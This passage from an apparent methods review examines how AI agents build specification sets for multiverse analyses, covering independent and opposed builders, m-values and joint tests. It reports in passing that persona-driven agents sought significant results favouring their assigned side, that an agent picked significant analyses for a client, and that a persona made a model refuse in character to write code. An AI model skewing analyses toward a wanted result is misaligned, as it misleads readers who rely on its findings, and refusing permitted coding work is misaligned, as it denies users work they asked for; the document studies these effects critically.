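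The auditor's own preferences may also have affected its judgments. The auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models that had done the analyses, and Sonnet's runs failed least often, at 18% compared with 26% to 48% for the others. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, but an auditor could also be more lenient towards methods it would have chosen itself.

Reviewing is difficult partly because each verdict has to cover an entire analysis. Two reviewers may both reject an analysis for unrelated reasons, or disagree because only one objects to a control variable. Balaji and colleagues argue that people should instead judge which individual options are acceptable. Their software shows where analyses differ but hides how each option affects the result, so that reviewers can't approve options based on the results they produce.

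### Strict and lax screens

A screen that is too strict can remove sound specifications that contradict a finding, and one that is too lax can dilute a sound result with bad analyses. Suppose 90 of 100 sound specifications support a finding. If the builder finds reasons to reject the ten that disagree, the support rate rises to 100%. If the builder instead keeps all 100 and admits another 300 bad specifications, of which 10% support the finding, the rate falls to 30%.

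Paper E illustrates why it can help to be strict about which specifications are admissible. Its treatment reached different groups at different times, and the published analysis used groups that had already received it as controls for later ones. Those groups may still be responding to the treatment, which can distort the comparison. When the agents broke down the published estimate, they found that it came entirely from these comparisons, and that the remaining comparisons showed an effect in the opposite direction. Admitting the flawed comparisons would have made the finding look better supported than it was.

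Strict screening can exclude the published specification itself, as it did in Paper I. The treated and comparison groups had been on different trends before the treatment, and the difference was almost as large as the published effect. The screening agent reasonably required every specification to control for the trend, but the published one did not. The 10% survival rate therefore covers only specifications with that control and does not show how the conclusion would fare without the requirement. Such rulings also varied when Gao and Xiao reran their system with other models.

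Readers can correct a lax screen more easily than a strict one. If a builder publishes every result along with the options behind it, a reader who objects to an option can drop those specifications and recalculate the survival rate. A reader who thinks the builder rejected too much has to run the missing specifications. Since extra runs take so little effort, the builder could also run the rejected specifications and publish them separately, with the reason for each rejection. Keeping them out of the headline figures would address the concern about burying good analyses.

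The same approach would suit questionable options, which made up a third of all those proposed for the ten papers. A builder could report one survival rate for specifications that use only valid options and another that also includes specifications with questionable ones. The borderline rulings hardly matter if the two rates are close, but if the rates are far apart, the conclusion depends on those rulings and the reader can look up the reasons for them.

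## Specification sets built by independent parties

One remedy for a biased specification set is to have it built by a person or agent who has no stake in the result and has not seen it. This independent party proposes and screens the options. The author supplies the question, data and code, and accepts whatever set comes back. Gao and Xiao came closest to testing this when they had a second company's model rebuild the sets for their ten papers.

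### Four kinds of independence

A builder can be independent in one sense and not in another:

- Independence from the author means that the builder gains nothing if the published finding holds up.
- Independence from the results means that the builder finishes the list before seeing what any option does to the estimate.
- Independence from other builders means that nobody who writes a list has seen anyone else's.
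- Independence of training and habits means that the builders learned from different sources, so that they tend to overlook different things.

An economist with no stake in the immigration debate is independent of the author but may know from published work that stock measures tend to give negative estimates. Hiding the new results from the economist would not remove that knowledge.

*Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021) describes how, in 1857, four scholars independently translated an Assyrian inscription that none of them had seen before, to check whether people had really deciphered the language. Their versions matched almost perfectly. The match was persuasive because the four had not conferred, but if they had all learned from the same faulty dictionary, they would have agreed on its errors too. Similarly, a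 journal can appoint an outsider to build a specification set, hide the estimates and keep the builders apart, but it can't undo what the builders have already learned.

Gao and Xiao's original assessments were only partly independent. The agents had no stake in the ten papers, and they settled the list of options before any alternative estimate existed. But the agent that proposed options and the agent that screened them both ran on Claude Opus 5, so they probably tended toward the same choices. Both could also query the data as they worked, so only the order of the steps kept them from seeing the results.

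The models may also have been trained on the papers, since all ten came out before the models' training cutoffs. Gao and Xiao think this is unlikely to matter, because the papers do not contain the alternative analyses that the agents had to find. But a published critique might contain them, and a rule against looking one up does not prevent a model from using one that was in its training data.

### A second company's model on the same papers

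The rerun used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a blind protocol. The model carried out the whole procedure on all ten papers, from proposing options to writing the report. It reproduced every paper's published estimates, and all ten specification sets passed the code review.

To compare the two models' rulings, Gao and Xiao took each option at the forks that the first run had crossed and matched it by hand to its counterpart in the rerun, if it had one. The models agreed on 221 of the 334 matched options (66%). They gave opposite rulings (valid versus invalid) on only 17 options, so the other 96 disagreements presumably involved the middle grade, "questionable".

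Agreement ranged from 45% on Paper I to 88% on Paper B. It was 74% for estimation choices, such as the estimator, fixed effects and weights, and 60% for choices about what is measured and on whom, such as the outcome, control group and control variables. The lower agreement on the second group raises concern about selective construction, because the choice of measure can matter most, as it did in the immigration data.

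The 66% figure covers only options that both models proposed, so an option on only one list did not count as a disagreement. It therefore measures how far the two screens agree, and it would have been the same if either list had contained many more options that the other lacked.

The two runs produced these results:

| Paper | Kept the published sign (first run / rerun) | Survived (first run / rerun) | Gao and Xiao's reading |
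|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% / 91% | 30% / 0% | Split over the significance test |
| B | 72% / 94% | 9% / 30% | Same: direction holds, significance is weak |
| C | 95% / 67% | 3% / 6% | Same: significance fails |
| D (first outcome) | 99% / 92% | 78% / 0% | Split over the significance test |
| E | 22% / 0% | 0% / 0% | Same: no support |
| F (secondary analysis) | 68% / 71% | 20% / not comparable | Same |
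| G | 95% / 88% | 17% / 6% | Same: marginal |
| H | 77% / 100% | 0% / 38% | Split over the significance test |
| I | 64% / 50% | 10% / 46% | Split over a missing control |
| J | 93% / 48% | 47% / 0% | Same: no convincing effect |

Gao and Xiao count six agreements out of ten, based on their reading of the results rather than a numerical rule. They count Paper J as an agreement even though its survival rate fell from 47% to 0%, because the surviving specifications in the first run had already been discounted for failing a placebo test, and the rerun's version of the published analysis gave an estimate indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.81). On Paper F, the rerun covered only the secondary analysis.

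Between the two runs, the survival rate changed by a median of 30 percentage points across the nine papers with comparable figures. The share of specifications with the published sign changed by a median of 18 points across all ten papers. Nobody was trying to reach a particular answer in either run, so differences of this size can come from the builder's habits and judgement alone. Readers should allow for this variation when they see a survival rate from only one independent builder.

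Paper I's result changed because GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed the control for differing trends before the treatment, which the first run had included in every specification. In the rerun, 46% of specifications supported the conclusion, compared with 10% in the first run. Someone who read only the rerun would have seen a blind, honest multiverse analysis that looked complete. The published analysis had also left the control out, so a builder who starts from the author's code may inherit the author's omissions.

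In every case Gao and Xiao observed, omitting a fork made the rerun more favourable to the published finding. They point out that omitting options that favour a finding would have the opposite effect, so a critic can't assume that independent sets are always biased towards the published finding.

### A third model's rulings

The two runs differed on which significance test should count for Papers A, D and H. Gao and Xiao therefore had a third model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, redo the screening for those three papers and for Paper B, on which the earlier runs had agreed.

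For Paper B, all three models independently required standard errors that reflect the units that received the treatment, as econometrics textbooks recommend.

For Paper H, the first run tested the specifications by redrawing the random assignment, and none survived. The second model chose the kind of bootstrap that the paper used, and 38% of specifications survived. GPT-6 Astra also chose the bootstrap and rated redrawing the assignment as questionable.

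For Paper D, the first run had compared the real policy date with false dates from earlier years. Both OpenAI models concluded that so few units had been assigned to treatment or control that no available test could give an informative p-value. GPT-6 Astra added that false dates can expose a faulty design but cannot justify a p-value. It was stricter on Paper A, where it refused to certify any of the proposed tests and listed the conditions a valid one would have to meet.

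The two models that agree on Papers D and H come from the same company and may share its training methods, so the two-to-one majority is weaker evidence than it seems. The four papers also can't be used to estimate how often models agree, because Gao and Xiao chose three of them because the models disagreed on them. Gao and Xiao observe that the models agreed where the decisive fork has a settled textbook answer and split where several methods are defensible. If this holds more widely, independent builders will agree most readily on choices where an author had little freedom.

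### Lists built by experts

Psychologists have tried a version of this remedy with people. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis* (Heyman, Pronizius and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the discretion of whoever builds the specification set by collecting options from many experts and then asking experts to judge them.

The test case concerns word recognition. People recognise "dog" faster just after seeing "cat" than after seeing an unrelated word, and the size of this effect varies between word pairs. The question was whether pairs with a large effect in English also have a large effect in German. The data covered 8,808 participants and 1,000 matched pairs.

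The team fixed the final statistical analysis and crowdsourced only the data preparation. They collected preparation steps from 34 published papers and from a survey in which 64 researchers described what they would do. The merged list had 18 forks with between 2 and 25 options each, which combine into 1.7 billion specifications. In a second survey, 56 respondents from the same group judged whether each option was appropriate, and could also answer that they did not know.

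The set included every option that at least 29 of the 56 respondents approved. Nine forks still had more than one option, which gave 11,520 specifications, and the team ran all of these with the steps in two different orders. All the correlations were significant and ranged from 0.27 to 0.31. The team also ran the preferred sequences of steps of 53 individual respondents, which gave a wider range, from 0.20 to 0.33.

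Part of the difference comes from an option that the vote removed. Silverman's test can identify participants whose response times form more than one cluster, and a group of unusually low correlations all came from analyses that excluded these participants. Of the 56 respondents, 32% thought excluding them was appropriate, 18% thought it inappropriate and 50% did not know. That is 64% support among those with an opinion, but "don't know" effectively counted as a no. Keeping the participants got 28 votes, also one short of passing, so the fork was dropped from the set and in practice they stayed in. The correlation was positive either way, but with a more fragile finding, a vote like this could remove the one unfamiliar option that overturns it.

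Balaji and colleagues describe the method as crowdsourcing which options are equivalent, but the respondents judged whether options were appropriate, which is a weaker requirement. For instance, immigrant stock and immigrant flow are both appropriate measures, but they answer different questions. Short et al. list defensibility and equivalence as separate things to evaluate, and a survey would need to ask about both.

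The experts were also less independent than outsiders would have been. All of them belonged to the project that had collected the data, and they earned co-authorship by completing both surveys. They judged options they had helped to propose. The core team still decided how to group the answers, word them, and turn them into code. The exercise took about 15 months.

Heyman and colleagues discarded three survey answers that came from ChatGPT. They argue that contributors should supply their own expertise, and that relying on such tools could reduce the variety of options. This loss of variety is a greater concern now that a research team can easily get all its proposals from one model.

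The guidance by Aczel and colleagues deals with many-analyst studies, but much of it applies to building a specification set. Fifty methodologists, including organisers of earlier studies, agreed on ten recommendations. Organisers should decide who is eligible and how many analysts they need before recruiting anyone, and should justify both. They should pose the research question without revealing which methods they prefer or what they expect to find. The analysts should not discuss their work until all the initial reports are in. Afterwards, the organisers should report how they protected this independence, how many analyses they omitted or the analysts withdrew, and why.

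The guidance also suggests hiding the results from analysts, for example by having them write their code on simulated data, which the organisers then run on the real data. It warns that organisers who clean the data themselves may pass on their own preferences. Analysts can keep a log of the options they considered and rejected, which would help a critic tell these apart from options nobody thought of. Once the analyses are in, organisers can split them into individual choices and recombine these into a larger specification set.

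### Pooling several lists

After the rerun on Paper I, Gao and Xiao recommend combining proposals from several models in one set. Running the same model more often would probably add less, because the agents in their pilot mostly rediscovered the same forks. The word-recognition study supports pooling different kinds of sources, because some options that won a majority came only from the survey, such as removing responses faster than 50 milliseconds, and others only from the published papers, such as removing responses slower than 2,500 milliseconds.

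The overlap between two lists can also be used to estimate roughly how many options both missed, just as the number of fish in a lake can be estimated from two catches. If one list has 40 options, the other has 30, and 20 appear on both, there are 50 distinct options on the lists and an estimated total of about 60 (40 × 30 / 20), so both missed about 10.

If the builders share habits, the true total can be much higher than the estimate. Suppose there are 100 options, of which 60 are familiar from published research and 40 would never occur to either builder. Two builders who draw independently from the familiar 60 could easily produce the same two lists, and the estimate would again be 60, because the other 40 options don't affect the overlap.

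A third builder with different habits could reveal that the first two missed some options. If this builder can think of any of the 100 options and lists 20, about ten will already be among the 50 that the first two named. This suggests that the pooled list covers only half of the options, so the estimated total is 100. Another run of a model already used would probably have confirmed the earlier, incorrect estimate.

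The estimate can also be too high if the person comparing the two lists fails to recognise that some entries are the same option. If they miss five of the 20 matches, the overlap drops to 15 and the estimate rises to 80. Balaji and colleagues treat two decisions as one option if swapping them would not change what the analysis did. When in doubt, they keep the decisions separate, since a wrong merger creates false agreement. That rule is sensible for mapping forks, but it would inflate an estimate based on overlap.

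All these numbers are invented. The comparison between Gao and Xiao's two runs can't supply real ones, because it leaves out the options that only one model proposed. Publishing both complete lists, with the matches marked, would be enough for a first estimate. It would make sense to count only valid options, since a set loses nothing by omitting bad ones.

Pooling makes a set larger, so somebody has to cut it down. With ten forks, going from three options at each to four raises the number of specifications from 59,049 to over a million. Gao and Xiao aim for 100 to 250 specifications per analysis, so whoever chooses which forks to combine has a large influence on the result. Heyman and colleagues mention drawing a random sample of the approved specifications instead. This prevents anyone from picking specifications to favour one side, though a small sample may miss important combinations.

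Results from a pooled set still need to be broken down by fork. If each of the two runs on Paper I supplied half of the specifications, the combined survival rate would be about 28%, which would hide how much survival depends on the control for earlier trends.

### Shared training, outside knowledge and the choice of builder

The main objection to using several AI models is that they were trained on much the same literature. Claude and GPT models both fit trend regressions in every run of the finance experiments, although most of the human teams did not. When two models agree that an option is valid, they may be right, or they may only have learned the same convention. In the rerun, both models also worked within the framework that Gao and Xiao designed, which probably produced some of the agreement.

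An author's wish for a particular result and a discipline's habits are separate sources of bias, so an outside model can remove the author's bias even if it shares every habit of the discipline. To address the bias from those habits, a study needs people or models that were trained differently, or a list drawn from another field's methods.

Outsiders may also lack the knowledge to build a sensible set. On Paper F, GPT-5.6 Sol judged the secondary analysis by the direction of the main finding, although the two analyses should have opposite signs. As a result, it counted 29% of estimates as supporting the paper, when 71% did. An author would probably have spotted this error at once. The model also planned many specifications that could not run, including 128 of 192 on Paper E and half of 240 on Paper J.

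Gao and Xiao say that authors should be able to inspect an assessment, correct mistakes and answer disputed rulings before anyone publishes it under their names. This gives authors back some influence, but readers can see which specifications changed and why if the authors' objections and the builder's replies appear alongside the results.

Someone also has to choose the builders, and that choice can affect the result. Someone defending Paper D's first result would prefer the model that gave a survival rate of 78%, while a critic would prefer the one that gave 0%. Assessments cost little enough that either could try several models and publish the most convenient set. People who recruit human experts have similar freedom. Heyman and colleagues warn that surveying only a few close colleagues could bias the set, and Aczel and colleagues say that their panel did not settle how to determine the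 number or eligibility of analysts.

Organisers could limit this freedom by naming several builders before any of them starts and then publishing every set. For Paper D, readers would have seen both 78% and 0%, along with the disagreement about the significance test that led to the two figures.

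## Specification sets built by opposed parties

An independent builder has no reason to hide an option, but also no strong reason to look for a missing one. In Gao and Xiao's rerun, for example, the second model never proposed the control for earlier trends that had undercut Paper I's finding. A critic of Paper I would have had a motive to look for that control. The second remedy uses this motive by having two builders who want different answers propose specifications for the same set, so that each has reason to add what the other would prefer to leave out.

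### Adversarial collaboration among researchers

The idea comes from adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree work together to resolve their dispute. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) describes the usual form, in which proponents of competing theories jointly design experiments that can tell the theories apart. The largest example is COGITATE, a continuing project on theories of consciousness. It began partly because the rival theories had developed with little contact between their supporters. Joint design stops each side from running only the tests it expects its theory to pass.

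A dispute about specifications is harder to settle this way because the data already exist and no new experiment will decide it. McQueen and Müller developed a five-step template for disputes without an experiment and tried it on one of their own disagreements in philosophy and the foundations of physics. The disputants design a procedure together, agree on what would count as progress, and have a publishable result only once they meet that condition. *Realism about the external world* (2026), which presents the outcome of such a collaboration, warns that it is much harder to get theorists to give up their theories when no experiment provides an objective standard.

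The same problem arises with a specification set, since either side can keep defending its preferred option after seeing the results. In the dispute over ideological bias in immigration research, much depended on whether to adjust for the researchers' disciplines. If the two sides had drawn up one list together, they could have argued about that adjustment before running the analysis and agreed on what to conclude if the result depended on it. But people who volunteer for a joint project are probably more willing to compromise than most opponents, so a procedure for building sets needs rules that work even when the two sides lack goodwill.

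### Rules for building the set

Either party may add options, but neither may delete them. If both could delete, each would remove the options that hurt its case. In the worked example with invented numbers, one side would remove immigrant stock and the other immigrant flow, leaving nothing to estimate. If they can only add, a defender can still list only flow, but the critic will then add stock. The parties should take turns until both have nothing to add. Otherwise, whoever goes last can add an option the other has no chance to answer.

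**A neutral screen applies to both lists.** Without a screen, the add-only rule would admit any bad specification a party proposed. If each side screened the other's proposals, it could reject the unwelcome ones as invalid, and if each screened its own, nearly everything would pass. The screener should therefore belong to neither side, and should not know who proposed an option or how it affects the estimate. The system in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* similarly never lets an agent review its own output, and it requires the output of every step to pass an automated check before work continues.

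The parties also need to know that the screener treated both lists the same way. ForkSCOPE, the system by Balaji and colleagues, keeps its prompts fixed and identifies each by a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if even one word does. Opposed parties could compare hashes to confirm that the screener used the same prompts for both lists.

**Near-duplicate options count as one.** Otherwise a party could add variants of its preferred option until they dominated the set, as with the extra flow measures in the worked example. Software such as ForkSCOPE can group differently worded versions of one option, but the neutral party still has to decide whether measures such as net migration and asylum applications count as one option or two.

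These rules leave open when the parties should see results. Agents with opposed personas got nearly the same average estimates in their first ten specifications and diverged only as results came in. Two such agents might therefore submit much the same standard list if they can't see results. If both can see every estimate, each knows what to add, but each will also collect specifications that favor its side by chance. The combined set would then contain too many extreme results in both directions.

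### How Agentic Bootstrap works

Agentic Bootstrap, by Miao and colleagues, is the fullest attempt to build a specification set from opposed perspectives. It keeps the data fixed and has AI agents produce many different analyses, whereas an ordinary bootstrap resamples the data to measure how much an estimate would vary.

Given a dataset and a question, a language model writes three personas: one that expects a positive effect, one that expects a negative effect, and a neutral one with no stated belief. For the immigration question, 20 agents per persona ran about 100 specifications each, or about 6,000 in total. The system logged every specification, including those tried and abandoned. It dropped results without a usable estimate or standard error, and put the rest through critique, revision and a methodological review. The 4,392 that passed form the reference distribution, against which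 a reader can compare any published estimate.

The design meets two of the three rules. An agent could not delete a logged specification, and all three groups faced the same review. The reviewing model and the model that produced the analyses came from different companies. The reviewer's instructions were to pass any analysis that a competent researcher could defend, even one it would not have chosen. But Miao and colleagues did not merge near-duplicates, so an analysis that many agents ran with small variations has more influence than one that a single agent ran.

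Agentic Bootstrap pools the results of opposed searches, but each agent worked alone. Agents could not see what those with the opposite belief had left out, so neither side could fill the other's gaps.

### The m-value

The m-value is the probability that an analysis drawn from the reference distribution gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Its two-sided formula is

*m* = 2 × min{ Pr(*T* ≤ *t*₀), Pr(*T* ≥ *t*₀) }

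where *t*₀ is the reported result and *T* is the result, on the same data, of an analysis drawn at random from the reference distribution. The formula takes whichever tail is smaller and doubles it, as a two-sided p-value usually does. If 44 of the 4,392 specifications gave a result at least as high as the reported one, the tail would be 1% and the m-value 0.02.

A p-value concerns one fixed analysis repeated on new data, while an m-value describes how unusual a result is among other analyses of the same data. A finding can have both a tiny p-value and a small m-value, which means it is statistically strong but few other analyses produce anything like it. A large m-value means only that a result is typical of the reference set, so a badly wrong estimate will have a large m-value if every analysis in the set shares the same bias.

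If a reported analysis is a random draw from the reference distribution, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 5% of such analyses will have an m-value below 0.05. This benchmark applies only if people reporting results choose their methods in the same proportions as the agents did.

For the immigration question, the central 95% of the reference runs from a Z statistic of −5.3 to 2.9, and a report that falls outside this interval has an m-value below 0.05. The interval includes clearly significant findings of both signs. In effect size, it is 0.040 wide, while the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis is 0.014 wide. A reader who sees only one analysis and its confidence interval would greatly underestimate how much the answer depends on the choice of analysis.

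The m-value is less precise than the count of 4,392 specifications implies. If the specifications were independent, an m-value of 0.05 would have a standard error of about 0.005. But they came from only 60 agent runs, and specifications from the same run tend to resemble one another. If each run counted as a single draw, the standard error would be about 0.04. The actual standard error is between these two values, and Miao and colleagues account for the similarity within runs by resampling whole runs when they calculate uncertainty.

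### How the reference changes the m-value

The m-value depends on who builds the reference, just as a survival rate depends on who builds the specification set. Suppose a study reports a positive effect, and 8% of the pro-immigration agents' specifications and 2% of the anti-immigration agents' specifications give a result at least as high. The m-value then depends on how many specifications of each kind are in the reference:

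| Reference distribution | Share at least as high | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| Anti only | 2% | 0.04 |
| Three anti for every pro | 3.5% | 0.07 |
| Equal numbers | 5% | 0.10 |
| Pro only | 8% | 0.16 |

Every row uses the same claim, data and individual specifications. A critic who wants an m-value below 0.05 has to keep the pro-immigration share of the reference below one-twelfth, while a defender can add pro-immigration agents until the claim looks ordinary. *Inference after coding agents* similarly points out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make strongly negative findings look typical without changing the findings themselves.

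Miao and colleagues acknowledge that an m-value has meaning only relative to a stated reference. Using equal numbers of specifications from each side is a sensible convention, but still a choice. A safer practice would be to publish the m-value from each side's specifications alone, here 0.04 and 0.16. When the same tail is the smaller one on both sides, any mixture gives a value between the two, so readers can see how much the weights could change the result.

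Miao and colleagues also rebuilt the reference with OpenAI's Codex and recalculated the m-values of the human analyses. The two sets of m-values had a rank correlation of 0.93. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because among reports on the same side of the median, the one with the more extreme Z has the smaller m-value under any reference. Two references with the same centre but very different spreads could therefore rank the reports identically. For example, if both were normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, a report with a Z of 2.5 would have an m-value of 0.01 under the first and 0.40 under the second, but the rank correlation would still be perfect.

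The two references agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the reports, compared with about 77% if each had flagged 13.5% of them at random. About 63 reports still changed category, compared with about 121 that the original reference flagged. Both references used the same types of persona, so the comparison tests the effect of changing the model but not the types of persona.

### What human results in the tails reveal

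Miao and colleagues used the reference to assess 897 specifications from 42 human teams in the many-analyst study on immigration. About 121 of these (13.5%) had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 45 (5%) expected from random draws from the reference. The excess was smaller below 0.01, at 1.8% compared with an expected 1%. Miao and colleagues consider the excess consistent with substantial selective reporting.

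The human teams may instead have used methods that the agents never tried. About 80% of the human specifications came from families of statistical models that the agents also used, and the other 179 or so did not. If 5% of the overlapping specifications fell in the tails, as expected, nearly half of the other 179 would have had to fall there to produce the total of 121. That is a high proportion, so model families the agents never used are unlikely to account for the whole excess.

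The 80% figure does not rule out large differences within the shared model families, since two linear regressions can differ in the countries, control variables, immigration measure and standard errors they use. The agents also worked from a list of seven kinds of choice to vary, and Balaji and colleagues warn that prescribed lists can miss choices that analysts make.

Unequal screening is another possible explanation. The agents' specifications went through revision and review, whereas the human ones needed only a known team stance and a usable Z statistic. This could greatly affect the standard errors. Immigration varies by country and year, so an analysis that treats roughly 150,000 survey respondents as independent evidence will produce standard errors that are far too small and Z statistics that are far too large. Review corrected such problems in the agents' work, but no one corrected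 them in the human teams' work.

The pattern among significant results fits this explanation at least as well as a search for significance. Of the significant human analyses, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the significant agent analyses. Since every result outside the interval from −5.3 to 2.9 is significant, these percentages imply that about 34% of all human specifications were significant, compared with about 30% of the agents'. The human teams reported significant results only slightly more often, but their significant results were more extreme. Searching for a p-value below 0.05 would mainly produce extra results just past the threshold.

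One report in the tail, from an anti-immigration team, gave an estimate of −0.35, with a Z of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03. On the agents' scale, this would mean that support for welfare falls by 35 percentage points whenever the immigrant share rises by one point. The team probably used a different scale or made an error. The m-value correctly marks the result as unusual, but it doesn't show whether the cause was an unfamiliar method, a mistake, or a deliberate choice.

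Selective reporting remains possible. The reference already includes searches by agents with strong beliefs, which probably widened its tails, so a report has to be quite extreme to fall outside it. A better test would put the human specifications through the same repair and review as the agent specifications, then compare them only with agent specifications that use the same measures and methods. Any remaining excess would be better evidence of selection, though only a log of what the teams ran and left out could establish it. The very small p-values that Miao and colleagues report for the excess, around 10⁻¹⁰ and below, come from a test that treats all 897 specifications as independent, even though each team supplied about 21 on average.

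### When opposed personas stop disagreeing

Agentic Bootstrap needs agents that search in different directions, and newer models may not. *Inference after coding agents* repeats the persona experiment on immigration with three models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in the original experiment, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported significant negative effects, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant positive effects. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its persona.

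The average gap in Z statistics was 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6. With the newer models it was 0.4 and 0.2, in the opposite direction to the personas. The original gap may also have been smaller than the 5.7 in Miao and colleagues' text, since their supplementary figure shows 4.2. The rerun used corrected data because the original study's published file assigned some respondents to the wrong countries. Sonnet 4.6 produced a gap of 3.8 on the faulty file, so this error does not explain why the newer models behaved differently.

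A realistic request did not create opposition either. When an imaginary pro-immigration think tank asked GPT-6-Luna for a compelling finding, the agent led with the same analysis in 13 of 20 runs. In that analysis, more immigration went with less support for the unemployed. The agent also led with it in 11 of 20 runs for an anti-immigration client. Compared with 811 analyses pooled from these two groups and 20 neutral runs, the shared finding had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23. Yet the agent was more likely to choose that analysis when the result was significant. An m-value can miss this kind of selection because agents on every side look for the same sort of result.

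The effect of a persona varies between models in other tasks too. In the programming experiments of *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), the Linnea persona cut Claude Opus's share of correct answers from 0.92 to 0.67, partly because the model refused in character to write code. The same persona cut GPT-5.5's share only from 0.97 to 0.95. A persona may therefore have no effect on a builder, or may make it worse at the job without making it more partisan.

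Users of opposed agents should check that the two sides propose different options, for example by comparing how often each uses stock and flow. Giving each agent an explicit task may work better than giving it a belief. One agent could look for valid specifications that weaken the claim, and the other for valid ones that strengthen it. In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, agents told to search for support shifted their conclusions strongly, but many of their analyses failed review. This approach would therefore depend heavily on the neutral screen.

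### Blind spots, flooding and false doubt

Two opponents can add only the options they know about. None of the 150 agents in Gao and Xiao's pilot averaged relative changes, and giving them opposite beliefs would not have taught them that method. Opponents can also agree to ignore an option that helps neither of them. In the human study on immigration, 12 verdicts were that the data could not test the hypothesis. A party that wants a positive answer and a party that wants a negative one both have reason to leave out the analyses that lead to this verdict. A third party with no preferred answer, and ideally with different training, would be more likely to include them.

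A party may also try to overwhelm the set with specifications that favour its side. Merging near-duplicates does not prevent this, because a determined party can find many analyses that are distinct and technically valid but not very informative. *IPMAN* notes that Linde and colleagues use the phrase "flooding the zone" for multiverse analyses that give little attention to the individual specifications. An equal quota for each party would limit the number of specifications, but a party with only ten good ones would have an incentive to fill the rest of its quota with poor ones. A maximum that no party has to reach avoids this, and giving each side a fixed weight removes most of the advantage of a longer list.

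Fixed weights give too much influence to a side with a much weaker case. Suppose 95% of the sound specifications for a question support a finding. The defender submits a representative selection, while the critic submits only combinations built around the few options that weaken the result, and 10% of those combinations support it. With half the weight on each side, support drops to about 53%, and a well-established finding looks like an open question. *IPMAN* cites Modrák's term for this danger, the "manufacturing of doubt".

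Reporting the results by fork can expose the problem. If the critic's contrary specifications all depend on one option, readers can ask whether that option is any good, and the overall percentage matters much less. If the contrary results share no option, the critic has probably collected chance failures without finding a weakness. Readers would need this breakdown even for an honest set. Jessica (2026), in *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, asks how much more, or less, people would learn from the average paper if an AI agent routinely built a multiverse analysis for it.

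Opposed parties do not always produce an even split of estimates. The immigration reference drew on equal numbers of pro- and anti-immigration agents, yet its estimates leaned clearly negative. The agents might have searched much harder for exceptions if they had seen each other's results and been told to oppose them.

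## Fixing the set in advance, or correcting for its construction afterwards

Independent and opposed builders change who writes the list of specifications. Another approach leaves the list to the author, who must fix it before seeing any results. If the author has already seen results, a statistical correction can sometimes estimate how much those results influenced the choices.

### What a joint test protects

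Timing matters for the significance test that Simonsohn and colleagues proposed for a whole specification curve. The test asks how inconsistent all the results, taken together, are with there being no effect. In a study with a randomly assigned treatment, it goes as follows:

1. Fix the list of specifications, and choose one number to summarize their results, such as the median estimate.
2. Run every specification on the real data and record the summary.
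3. Shuffle the treatment among the participants, which breaks any link between treatment and outcome, and run every specification again.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times, say 500.
5. Count the shuffled datasets whose summary is at least as extreme as the real one. If there are 19, the p-value is (19 + 1)/(500 + 1), or about 0.04.

If the treatment has no effect, the real data are equivalent to one more shuffle. Their summary is equally likely to take any rank among the 501 summaries, so it lands in the most extreme 5% about 5% of the time. Overlap between specifications doesn't invalidate the test, because every shuffled dataset goes through the same overlapping specifications.

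The test stops a researcher from presenting the one significant result out of 24 as if it were the only result, and stops a reader from counting 18 agreeing specifications as 18 separate pieces of evidence. Even if a builder lists nine flow measures and only one stock measure, the test gives a false positive at the intended 5% rate when the treatment does nothing, as long as the builder hadn't seen any results. But the null hypothesis is that no specification contains an effect, so a significant result from that set might come from the flow measures alone.

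Shuffling is harder to justify when the treatment wasn't assigned at random, because it also breaks the treatment's link with the control variables. Analysts can also disagree about what to shuffle in such cases, as the models did over Paper A. For grouped data, *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) instead randomly flips the signs of the contributions to each test statistic, using the same flips in every specification to preserve the dependence between them. The rule for combining the statistics has to be fixed in advance too, or a researcher could try several and keep the most favourable.

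Researchers also disagree about whether to test a multiverse jointly. *IPMAN* distinguishes an estimate-centric position, which uses the multiverse to reach one verdict, from a specification-centric one, which uses it to find out which choices matter. In *Inference with specification curve analysis*, the developers of specr, a software package for specification curves, explain that they long hesitated to add the joint test because it was so unclear when a single verdict is appropriate.

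Rognon-Vael and Rossell (2026), in *E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis*, describe a misleading median in the 2019 study of teenagers and technology. The association with well-being was near zero for television but large for mobile phones, so the median over all technologies looked negligible. They prefer to test each pair of technology and outcome separately and control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings.

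The method uses e-values, which are measures of evidence that average at most 1 when there is no effect. In that case, such a measure reaches 20 at most 5% of the time, however the tests overlap. The method has lower power, so it can easily miss real effects unless the sample or the effect is large. It can also account only for the tests that somebody listed.

### Choosing among several sets

The joint test is no longer valid if the builder looks at the results of two specification sets and keeps the better one. The real data then had two chances to produce a strong result, while each shuffled dataset is run only through the set that was kept.

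If the two sets are independent and there is no effect, the chance that at least one passes at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. With ten sets, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With twenty sets, which a builder could run for about $34, it is 64%.

Sets built from the same data overlap, which reduces the inflation of the error rate. If two sets each have a 5% chance of giving a false positive, and half the time that one does, the other does too, the chance of at least one false positive is 5% + 5% − 2.5%, or 7.5%. If the two sets are identical, it stays at 5%.

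A builder can choose among several sets of specifications without running new analyses. If five options could each reasonably be included or left out, there are 32 possible sets, and the builder can compute the summary for each from the same results.

Software can prevent some of this selection. In *Boba* (2020), a program for building and exploring multiverse analyses, users explore the results, then confirm a warning before entering a view for statistical inference. They can't return to the earlier views after that, which discourages repeated testing. But they explore the results before deciding whether to leave out poorly fitting models, so they may already know how those models affect the answer. To keep results from influencing the choice of set, the software would have to lock the set before users see the first estimate.

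### Registering the set

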